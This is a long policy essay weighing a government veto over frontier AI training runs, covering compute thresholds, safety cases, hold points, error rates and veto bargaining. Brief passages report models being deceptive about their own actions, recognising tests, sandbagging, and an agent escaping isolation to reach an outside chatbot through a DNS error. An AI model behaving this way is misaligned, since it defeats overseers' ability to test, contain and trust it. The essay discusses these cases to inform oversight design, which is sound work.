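Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, rejected both complete deregulation and an FDA-style licensing agency in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He took the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model seriously, but doubted that one agency could handle every kind of harm a general-purpose technology might cause. He also expected the AI industry and groups opposed to AI to put pressure on the agency. He concluded that licensing would be "too deep a concentration of power" over a technology that the whole economy will use.

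Some evidence supports his point about pressure. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign a broader version of his June executive order, but he put it off. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order created only a voluntary review, and a body that could refuse an expensive training run would probably attract more lobbying.

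Ball returned to the subject in June in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The government had just restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Officials without a standard would therefore refuse every request. He also warned that if only a few groups could use the best models, they would mostly be groups that were already powerful, including the government. Ball joined OpenAI, one of the companies such a body would regulate, that month (Page 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He said the essay did not represent OpenAI's view, and his April article came before the move.

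The argument about scope defeats broad licensing but not a narrow veto, because a body that can object only to poor security or containment does not have to assess everything a model might do. The argument about power applies to both, because even a narrow veto would give officials leverage over a few very valuable companies. Supporters can reply that the government already has such leverage, with fewer controls, as the June restrictions showed. They can add that a statute with written grounds, a deadline and an appeal to a court would protect companies better. Ball agrees that clear rules are better than unpredictable ones, but he could still answer that Congress should limit the power officials already have before giving them a new one.

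### What a regulator can know

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because its abilities can emerge unexpectedly and depend on context. A user can use a helpful model for harm in one conversation, without redesigning it. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, thinks researchers do not yet know what, if anything, governments should control in AI development. A mistaken early rule could misdirect money and talent and be hard to reverse. He would first fund an independent research institute with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year.

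Ball adds that developers learn how to make models safe largely by watching people use them. He thinks Anthropic could have quickly improved the strict safeguards on its Fable model with data from a large public release. This is a reasonable argument against long delays before release, but less relevant to training. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) points out that public use may not reveal what happens when a company gives a model access to its research tools and training systems.

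This objection is very strong against a veto that depends on forecasts of a model's abilities, but much weaker against one limited to security, which an inspector can check before a run. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals. Opponents could accept those requirements but favor enforcing them with fines instead of a veto, though supporters would answer that a fine cannot undo a theft.

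Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback. Wallsten cites work by Steven Callander, who describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. While policymakers learn enough to act, the industry gains the political power to shape the rules in its favour.

### Large companies and open models

Much of a review's cost is the same whatever the project's size. Suppose each review costs a developer $10 million in staff time, tests and legal advice. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run and 10% to that of a $100 million run. Wallsten cites research by Filippo Lancieri and colleagues finding that heavy regulation of AI development can keep out new competitors and favour established firms. He also cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who find that market concentration has mixed effects on safety. A dominant company bears more of the harm it causes, so it has more reason to prevent that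 harm, but its failures affect more people and it is better placed to capture its regulator.

Sacks made a similar charge after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. He said the call smacked of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. Trump, by contrast, said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. The same rule could hardly both favor those leaders and bankrupt them. Amodei, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, argued for regulation because it also binds American companies that refuse to cooperate.

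Delay also costs developers money. Ball notes that they recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. But if every competitor has to wait equally long, none falls behind the others, so the delay is most harmful to a company whose rivals are exempt.

Much of this objection does not apply to a veto with a high threshold. ControlAI's licences would cover even operators with a few hundred chips, whereas a veto over runs above 10²⁶ operations would affect only a small number of companies with large budgets. The veto could still burden a challenger, which would face its first review just as it became large enough to compete with the leaders. The reviewing body could reduce this burden by charging fees in proportion to the size of the run and letting the run proceed if the body missed its deadline.

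Open-weight models are a harder case, even for a narrow veto. A rule that requires developers to protect their weights from theft makes little sense for a company that plans to publish them. Applied literally, it would ban open models above the threshold. That would sacrifice benefits Wallsten notes: outsiders can check open models for security flaws, and a variety of developers avoids a single point of failure. Lawmakers could instead limit the review of an open developer's run to containment and decide separately whether the developer may publish the weights. They could also exempt open models, as the federal review does, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). But an exemption would let a company avoid the veto by promising to publish.

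Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to restrictions on access because they let a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons that can compete with those companies. Such a commons is compatible with a veto, although it would also need clearance for its largest runs.

### The race with China

The Trump administration's main argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," the president said in September. In his June order, as printed in the Federal Register, he attributed American leadership partly to refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the order's licensing clause to the same concern for competitiveness. Trump also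 told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Unlike Ball's objection about scope, the objection about competition with China applies to any veto that binds only American companies. Even a justified refusal takes time, which a Chinese developer could use to catch up. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argues that a review of just 30 days matters because it also gives China longer to steal American technology.

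The burden of a veto would depend on how often the body used it and for how long. A two-week halt to fix a network connection would be much less of a burden than a general pause lasting until Congress created a new department. The Trump administration has accepted some delay. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's unpublished review framework as de facto licensing, although participation is formally voluntary.

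Supporters can also use the risk of theft to argue for a veto. If a Chinese intelligence service could copy a model from a badly protected data centre, finishing the run quickly would help China as well. A veto limited to security would then protect the American lead. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, a scholar of international relations goes further and argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. That would be true only to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models or copy them, and how strong foreign competitors are is a separate empirical question. China's own position might also make an agreement possible. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

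### Verification, disclosure and liability

Under Ball's alternative, Congress would make disclosure rules like those of California and New York national. Government agencies, including CAISI, would test frontier models for national-security risks. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect the largest developers to verify that their safeguards worked as claimed. None of these bodies would have the power to stop a training run, so no single official could use that power to favour one company over another.

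The reliability of private verification depends on who pays for it. Lorica compares it with credit rating before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many bad mortgage securities received top grades. He would prefer testers more like Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail. Such testers would produce more reliable findings, but the developer would still decide what to do about them.

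Disclosure has a similar limit. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, and Sam Coggins and colleagues, whose work Wallsten cites, found that it allowed the chief executive to override safety decisions. Publication exposed the weakness but gave no one outside OpenAI the authority to correct it.

Liability would let developers proceed and make them pay for the harm they cause. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined liability with required safety plans. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. Companies already feel some of this pressure. Sacks suggested that the developers calling for a slowdown were partly worried about product liability.

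Lorica describes two practical problems with liability. Courts may struggle to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it, and insurers have little historical data to price the risk. The first problem is smaller when the harm occurs during training or internal testing, because the developer controls both the model and its use. Liability could then work quite well for ordinary damage.

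Liability works badly for a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a company may go bankrupt after paying only a small part of the cost. Liability can therefore replace a veto for harms that money can repair, but not for the extreme cases that are the main reason for having a veto.

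### Rules that apply to the company

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of individual models or training runs. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing power.

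They prefer a test based on a company's annual spending because compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Counting the operations is also difficult. A law would have to specify whether the total includes work lost when a run fails and restarts, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Spending changes less quickly, and generalist legislators can understand it more easily.

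The approach also covers risks that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or combine several models that are each relatively safe alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, can concentrate on individual products because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make that medicine riskier.

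Suppose Alder, the invented developer, spends $1.4 billion on AI research this year and decides to combine three models, each trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold would not cover the project. Under the arrangement that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, Alder would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. These duties would apply whether or not Alder called the result a new model.

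A law of this kind could include a power to stop projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend particular duties, but the range they describe runs from disclosure to the regime for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. The disclosure of major decisions could also become a veto if Alder had to wait 45 days after reporting its decision and a review board could object during that time. The law would not need a perfect definition of a training run, because the board's order would name the project that had to stop.

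Alder would then have a reason to describe an important decision as routine, so the board would need inspectors who could examine projects Alder had not reported. The board should also be able to stop one project without suspending the whole company. If its only sanction were to withdraw Alder's licence, it would probably hesitate to act except in an emergency.

The company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with banking law's existing tests for common control. They are less confident about dangerous models from smaller developers. A company that spends $900 million a year would escape their sample rule, even if it planned a run above 10²⁶ operations. They suggest a law could also cover any developer that has already trained a model of that size, but this would still miss a newcomer's first large run. To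 cover that first run, a veto would have to apply to planned runs as well as finished ones.

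## Whether dangerous runs can be identified before they start

A reviewing body must first find out which planned runs to review, and then it needs enough evidence to refuse one. Counting the operations a run will use is still a workable way to find them, although the count is becoming a poorer guide to danger. Evidence for a refusal is much harder to get, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

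### Estimating the size of a run

Before pre-training starts, the developer has already chosen how many parameters the model will have and how much text it will learn from. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These two numbers give a good estimate of the compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

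Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, gives the same figure. The run was nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than 40% of the 10²⁶ threshold in several American proposals.

Outsiders who lack the developer's figures estimate training compute much less accurately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch then often estimates compute from a model's test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, this method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. That error would have put the model over the EU threshold. A law therefore needs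 to require developers to file the figures and penalize them for filing false ones.

Epoch listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Eight of the 33 had no numerical estimate. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-2025, a board would have received about 14 models a year under the lower threshold and perhaps one or two under the higher one. The numbers must be larger by now, since Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch's list also leaves out models that companies train but never release.

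### How a compute threshold ages

As developers find more efficient methods, they need fewer operations to reach the same ability. A dangerous ability that once required a run above the threshold can then appear in a run below it. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the time until an ability needs only a tenth of the compute is:

t = log 10 ÷ log *g*

Estimates of *g* vary a good deal, and 3 to 6 is a reasonable working range.

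| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 4 times | 1.7 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 |

Suppose that in January 2027 a model needs 10²⁶ operations of training to learn how to break into well-defended networks without help. If the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, a run of 10²⁵ would be enough by early 2029, or by the spring of 2028 if it falls sixfold.

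The tenfold rate is a guess about the future, included because AI may speed up the research that produces these gains. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training was conceivable as soon as 2027.

An ageing threshold is less of a problem for overseeing the leading developers than for overseeing those behind them. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world will probably use as much compute as it can get, so the board would see the first run likely to create a new danger. It would miss the imitations that need less compute a year or two later. Lowering the threshold would cover these, along with many harmless runs. Heim and Koessler also see possible reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models just above it pose little risk. A statute could let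 the board change the threshold after an annual public review, without a new law each time.

### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and reused models

The formula describes pre-training, but much recent progress has come from other stages. Pachocki's article included a chart of the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

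Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. The model generates many attempts at each task, which also uses compute, so the amount of text in the original dataset no longer determines the total. A developer can also stop and resume this stage repeatedly, so there is no obvious point where one run ends and another begins.

A total for training compute also excludes inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason longer or by running many copies on one problem. The system might then become dangerous without any new training run for a board to review.

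Developers can also train an existing model further. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Each further training run might fall below a law's threshold if only its new operations counted, but counting everything since the start of pre-training would require a filing for even a tiny adjustment to a large model.

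One compromise is to require developers to file again whenever later training adds a fixed share, perhaps 10%, to the model's total training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that would mean one filing for every further 3 × 10²⁵. The rule would still miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability, even though most of the compute went into the large one.

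### Triggers based on capability or on the company

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider a model's capabilities a better guide to danger than compute and would use them to decide when a project needs more safeguards. They think estimates of the risk itself would be ideal but are still too unreliable to settle a decision.

OpenAI already uses capability levels. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But finding a model's level requires testing it, so before a run starts, a board could apply these levels only to the developer's previous model.

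Pachocki's measure, perplexity, would be available earlier. Developers can forecast it before a run using scaling laws, which are regular relations they have found between the compute they use and the model's prediction error. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects improvements in pre-training methods. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

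Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger, however. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, that the score does not correspond to any useful task, and that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. A regulator could solve part of the problem by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every model on it, per character instead of per token, but the score would still miss the effects of reinforcement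 learning.

A test based on a company's spending, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover a long series of reinforcement learning runs on an old base model.

| Trigger | What the board can know before the run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The planned number of operations | Efficient smaller runs, distillation and longer reasoning |
| Capability level | Test results for earlier models | An ability that first appears in the new model |
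| Perplexity | The developer's forecast | Gains after pre-training |
| Company spending | Which developers are large | Dangerous runs at smaller companies |

The best arrangement would combine two of these. Companies above a spending threshold would file all their substantial runs, including reinforcement learning on existing models, and other developers would file any run above 10²⁶ operations. The board would then use capability tests to decide how closely to examine each file. Many harmless projects would have to file, which would delay them little under a veto but much more under prior approval.

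### What forecasts can show

Once the board has a file, it must decide whether to object, and a forecast of the model's abilities is a weak basis for that decision. Pachocki puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, at about 0.99. A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47% between the two models. Pachocki emphasises that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which scores.

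He expects more transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, forecasts a score of 0.69 for its next model. The board would have good reason to think the model would go beyond any tested so far, but no evidence that it could, for example, design a virus. If the statute required proof of a specific danger, a court would probably overturn a refusal to allow the run. If the statute instead let the board object because Alder had no reliable way to monitor such a model, the forecast would be useful evidence.

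OpenAI's leaders favour a standard of this second type for their first shared limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the criteria for crossing this limit should focus on whether developers can monitor the model. They did not say who would enforce the limit.

### What earlier models and security checks can show

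The developer's previous model is the closest testable substitute for the new one. Smaller trial runs are also useful. When OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A board could require a similar trial before allowing a much larger run.

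But a new model can behave worse than the last one. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. A board that relied on the earlier model's results would have expected less deception than the new model showed.

Tests can also miss faults in the model being tested. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

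Security is easier to examine because the computers, the network and the staff already exist. Inspectors can look for a route to the internet, try to copy a test file and measure how long a shutdown takes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training on isolated machines with no live internet access, where the company uses its strongest models to search for ways out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, a claim an inspector could check in an afternoon.

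Security inspections can also give false reassurance. OpenAI attacked its own research systems in August to find weaknesses, yet the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September did so through a configuration error in the domain name system, which converts website names into network addresses. An inspector who visited earlier that month might well have missed the error. But it was a specific fault that OpenAI could repair, so a board that knew about it would have had a clear reason to stop the run and a clear condition for letting it resume.

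### Safety cases

A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the method to development, including training and fine-tuning.

Alder's main claim might be that its run will not cause serious harm outside the company. To support it, Alder would make narrower claims: the model cannot reach the internet, monitors will detect any attempt to do so, and staff can stop the run within a minute. Each claim would need its own evidence. The board could object that Alder had tested its monitors only on an older and weaker model, without having to show that the new model was dangerous. Alder could then fix the gap by repeating the test.

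In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documentation before continuing any of its own frontier reinforcement learning runs. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process for reviewing training runs. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A colleague from outside the team then writes a "dissent report" on the weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the file, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically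 if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If a new discovery undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The dissent report would be especially useful to an outside board because it would show where the company's own staff had doubts. Under the proposal, though, OpenAI's managers make the decision. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A law could require developers to send the same file to the board and extend the duty to pre-training.

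Someone would also have to decide what "acceptably safe" means. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and consider a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI training run that precisely, and developers could be tempted to produce artificially low estimates to meet a numerical limit. The board would have to judge the quality of the argument instead, and two competent boards might reach different conclusions from the same file.

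The developer writes the safety case, so it chooses what to include. A board would need to speak to employees and read original records to find out what was missing. OpenAI's outside assessors may not have enough access to do this. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to interview more people. An inspector with similar limits might never discover evidence against the safety case, even if they could verify everything in it.

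### Hold points during training

A board could leave some questions to be settled during the run. It could let Alder start if security was adequate, then examine the model at hold points, which regulators in some other industries also use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, so much of the work would not be new.

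| Illustrative hold point for Alder | New evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Security tests, earlier models and the safety case | There is no model to test |
| After 10% of pre-training | Whether prediction error matches the forecast | Important abilities may appear later |
| End of pre-training | Tests of the complete base model | Reinforcement learning may add much more ability |
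| During reinforcement learning | Records of cheating, deception or attempts to escape | The model may recognise tests |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Alder already has a model worth stealing |

If Alder's model is predicting text much better than expected after using only about 10% of its pre-training compute, the board can demand more tests at the next hold point. Judging an unfinished model takes some skill, because it may answer badly until it gets a little extra training in following instructions. Testers who skip that step could easily underestimate the model.

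For some tests, Alder can save a checkpoint and give the board a copy while the main run continues. This is reasonable during pre-training, when the model has no tools and cannot act on other computers. It is riskier during reinforcement learning, because the model may be running programs while the board studies an earlier version.

The most important hold points should therefore come before the model gains new powers, such as access to tools or the company's own code, and not only at fixed percentages of the run. OpenAI, for example, required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before deploying it more widely inside the company. An outside board could step in at the same stage, but it would need access to the original results and enough time to question them.

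### Missed and mistaken refusals

A board can fail by allowing a dangerous run or by stopping a safe one. An illustrative example shows how often the second error could occur even if the board is quite good at its job. Suppose developers propose 20 large runs a year, one of which is dangerous. The board refuses 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones:

- Correct refusals: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 a year
- Mistaken refusals: 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 a year

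The board refuses 2.7 runs a year on average, and only 30% of those refusals are correct. It also lets a dangerous run through once every five years. These results depend heavily on how common dangerous runs are and how often the board refuses safe ones.

| Assumption | Dangerous runs refused each year | Safe runs refused each year | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
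| Board refuses only 2% of safe runs | 0.8 | 0.38 | 68% |
| A dangerous run occurs only once in five years | 0.16 | 1.98 | 7% |

A board that mistakenly refuses many runs could still be worthwhile. In the original example, it does more good than harm if stopping a dangerous run prevents more than about 2.4 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal causes (1.9 ÷ 0.8). If dangerous runs occur only once in five years, the threshold rises to about 12 times. A major catastrophe would easily do more than 12 times the damage of a mistaken refusal. But the calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the harm altogether, and another developer might make the same model a few months later.

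The two errors often have different causes. The board may miss a dangerous run because the model hides an ability, nobody has a test for a new ability, or an inspector overlooks a security fault. Under a veto, it may also miss one by failing to read the file before the deadline. It is more likely to refuse safe runs if it relies on cautious forecasts or has no clear standard for an acceptable safety case.

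Nobody knows what the real error rates would be, and permanent refusals would make them hard to discover. If Alder never trains the model, the board cannot find out whether its fears were justified, but a missed danger may become obvious. Officials would therefore hear much more about missed dangers than about needless refusals, and they might respond by refusing too often.

### Short, renewable holds

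A mistaken objection costs much less if it only delays a run than if it blocks it for good. Suppose Alder rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for a run of about three months. A 14-day hold would cost about $67 million if the chips stood idle, and less if Alder used them for other work. A permanent refusal could cost Alder the entire value of its model. At the rate of mistakes in the original example, mistaken holds would cost all developers together about $128 million a year.

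Developers have already accepted delays of this length. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Both companies chose these delays, but an outside order could come at a much less convenient time.

A hold also gives the board time to correct its first judgment. Suppose the board holds the same 2.7 runs a year and then reviews better evidence. If it clears 90% of the safe runs and keeps 90% of the dangerous ones on hold, 0.72 dangerous runs and 0.19 safe runs remain stopped each year. About 79% of the stopped runs are then dangerous, compared with 30% before. However, the board now misses 0.28 dangerous runs a year instead of 0.2. The improvement also depends on new evidence, because the board would probably repeat its mistakes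 if it reviewed the same papers again.

After releasing a run, the board could compare its original concerns with how the finished model behaved and adjust its standards. Similarly, Heim and Koessler think governments should be able to remove precautions based on compute if those precautions prove unnecessary.

Without firm rules for renewal, the board could keep renewing short holds indefinitely and never have to defend what had become a ban. A statute might let the board hold a run for the first 14 days on reasonable doubt. To renew the hold, the board would have to name the evidence still missing and explain why the run should not continue without it. After perhaps 60 days, it would have to justify the hold to a court. If it missed a renewal deadline, the run could resume.

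Two weeks is long enough to repair a network connection or repeat a failed test, but not to invent a new way of monitoring models, which is the sort of advance Pachocki wants before developers cross his first limit. If the board thinks Alder needs such an advance, it should refuse the run openly and state what would change its mind, because a hold renewed 50 times would harm Alder just as much and leave it unsure when it could start.

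## Whether a veto keeps its force when it is rarely used

The number of training runs a board refuses is a poor measure of its veto's strength, because a rarely used veto can be strong or weak. American presidents made only nine formal decisions on foreign investments between 2016 and 2025, yet their power over these investments still changes what companies do. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and that power has almost no effect on what Parliament passes. A board that refused two or three training runs a year would be using its veto more often than either. What developers change before the board decides is much better evidence of the veto's strength.

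### A developer's choice and a board's answer

In a simple two-stage model, Alder, the invented developer, chooses its safeguards, and then the board accepts or refuses the plan. Suppose the run is worth $1 billion to Alder before it pays for safeguards. Without the board, Alder would spend $50 million on them, but meeting the board's standard costs $240 million.

If Alder knows the standard and expects the board to apply it, Alder can predict which plans the board will refuse. The board would refuse a plan that spends $50 million on safeguards, so Alder would earn nothing. A plan that spends $240 million would be approved and leave Alder with $760 million. Alder therefore meets the standard and the board has nothing to refuse, but the veto has still produced $190 million of extra safeguards.

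Now suppose the board would never refuse anything, and Alder knows it. Alder spends $50 million and the board clears the run. This board also has a record of no refusals, but it has achieved nothing.

Political scientists call this kind of interaction veto bargaining. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) is mainly about the US president and Congress. If each side knows what the other wants, Congress never passes a bill that the president will successfully veto, because it would gain nothing. Cameron and McCarty conclude that how often presidents use a veto does not show how strong it is.

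Even when the other side has a veto, the side that makes the proposal has a large advantage. Suppose possible policies run from 0 to 1. The current law is at 0, the president's ideal is 0.25 and Congress wants 1. The president will accept anything up to 0.5, which is as far from his ideal as the current law is. Congress therefore proposes 0.5, and the president gains nothing. Similarly, a board that asks only whether a plan is better than no run will receive plans that are barely better. A written minimum standard, set before any developer files a plan, would let the board get better plans with the same veto.

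### Uncertainty, threats and second attempts

Refusals happen when the developer misjudges the board. Suppose Alder thinks there is a probability *p* that the board is strict and will insist on the $240 million plan. Otherwise the board will accept the $50 million one. The expensive plan earns $760 million for certain, while the cheap plan earns $950 million if the board is lenient and nothing if it is strict:

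Alder files the cheap plan if 950 × (1 − *p*) > 760, which means *p* < 20%

Cameron and McCarty derive a similar condition and find that vetoes become more likely as the expected gap between the two sides' preferences grows. A series of refusals may therefore mean only that the board's standard was unclear.

Alder will be more willing to risk a refusal if it can file again. If a refusal costs it only $100 million in delay and it can then submit the expensive plan, it will try the cheap plan first whenever *p* is below about 66%. First refusals then become more common, but a strict board still gets its safeguards in the end. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) analyses this process, in which the proposer learns from each rejection and may amend the next offer.

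Alder could also avoid some refusals by filing several acceptable plans at once. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that when the risk of a veto is high enough, the proposer can do best by letting the other side choose from the full range of options. Alder might offer one plan with complete network isolation and another with a much smaller run, and let the board approve either.

Threatening a veto can also take the place of using it. In Cameron and McCarty's account, Congress concedes more after a veto threat, even though the president is sometimes bluffing. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes three decades in which presidents routinely threatened vetoes while actual vetoes fell sharply. That pattern is consistent with the idea that much of the veto's influence came from threats, but it does not prove it.

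A president may veto a bill he prefers to the current law to look tough and get a better bill later. A new board would be similarly tempted to hold up a safe run. Having to give written grounds that a court can review makes it harder for the board to bluff or make an example of a company. The board loses some bargaining power, but that seems worthwhile when each delay can cost a company tens of millions of dollars.

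### Why refusal gets harder as the money is spent

In the model, the board does what it promised. A real board may not, because the best policy to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

Suppose Alder's run costs $2 billion and, if nothing goes wrong, will produce benefits worth $3 billion, including Alder's own revenue. Refusing the run before it starts gives up a net gain of $1 billion, so a board that weighs only these sums should refuse if it expects more than $1 billion of harm. Once Alder has spent $1.8 billion, finishing costs only another $200 million, so refusing gives up $2.8 billion.

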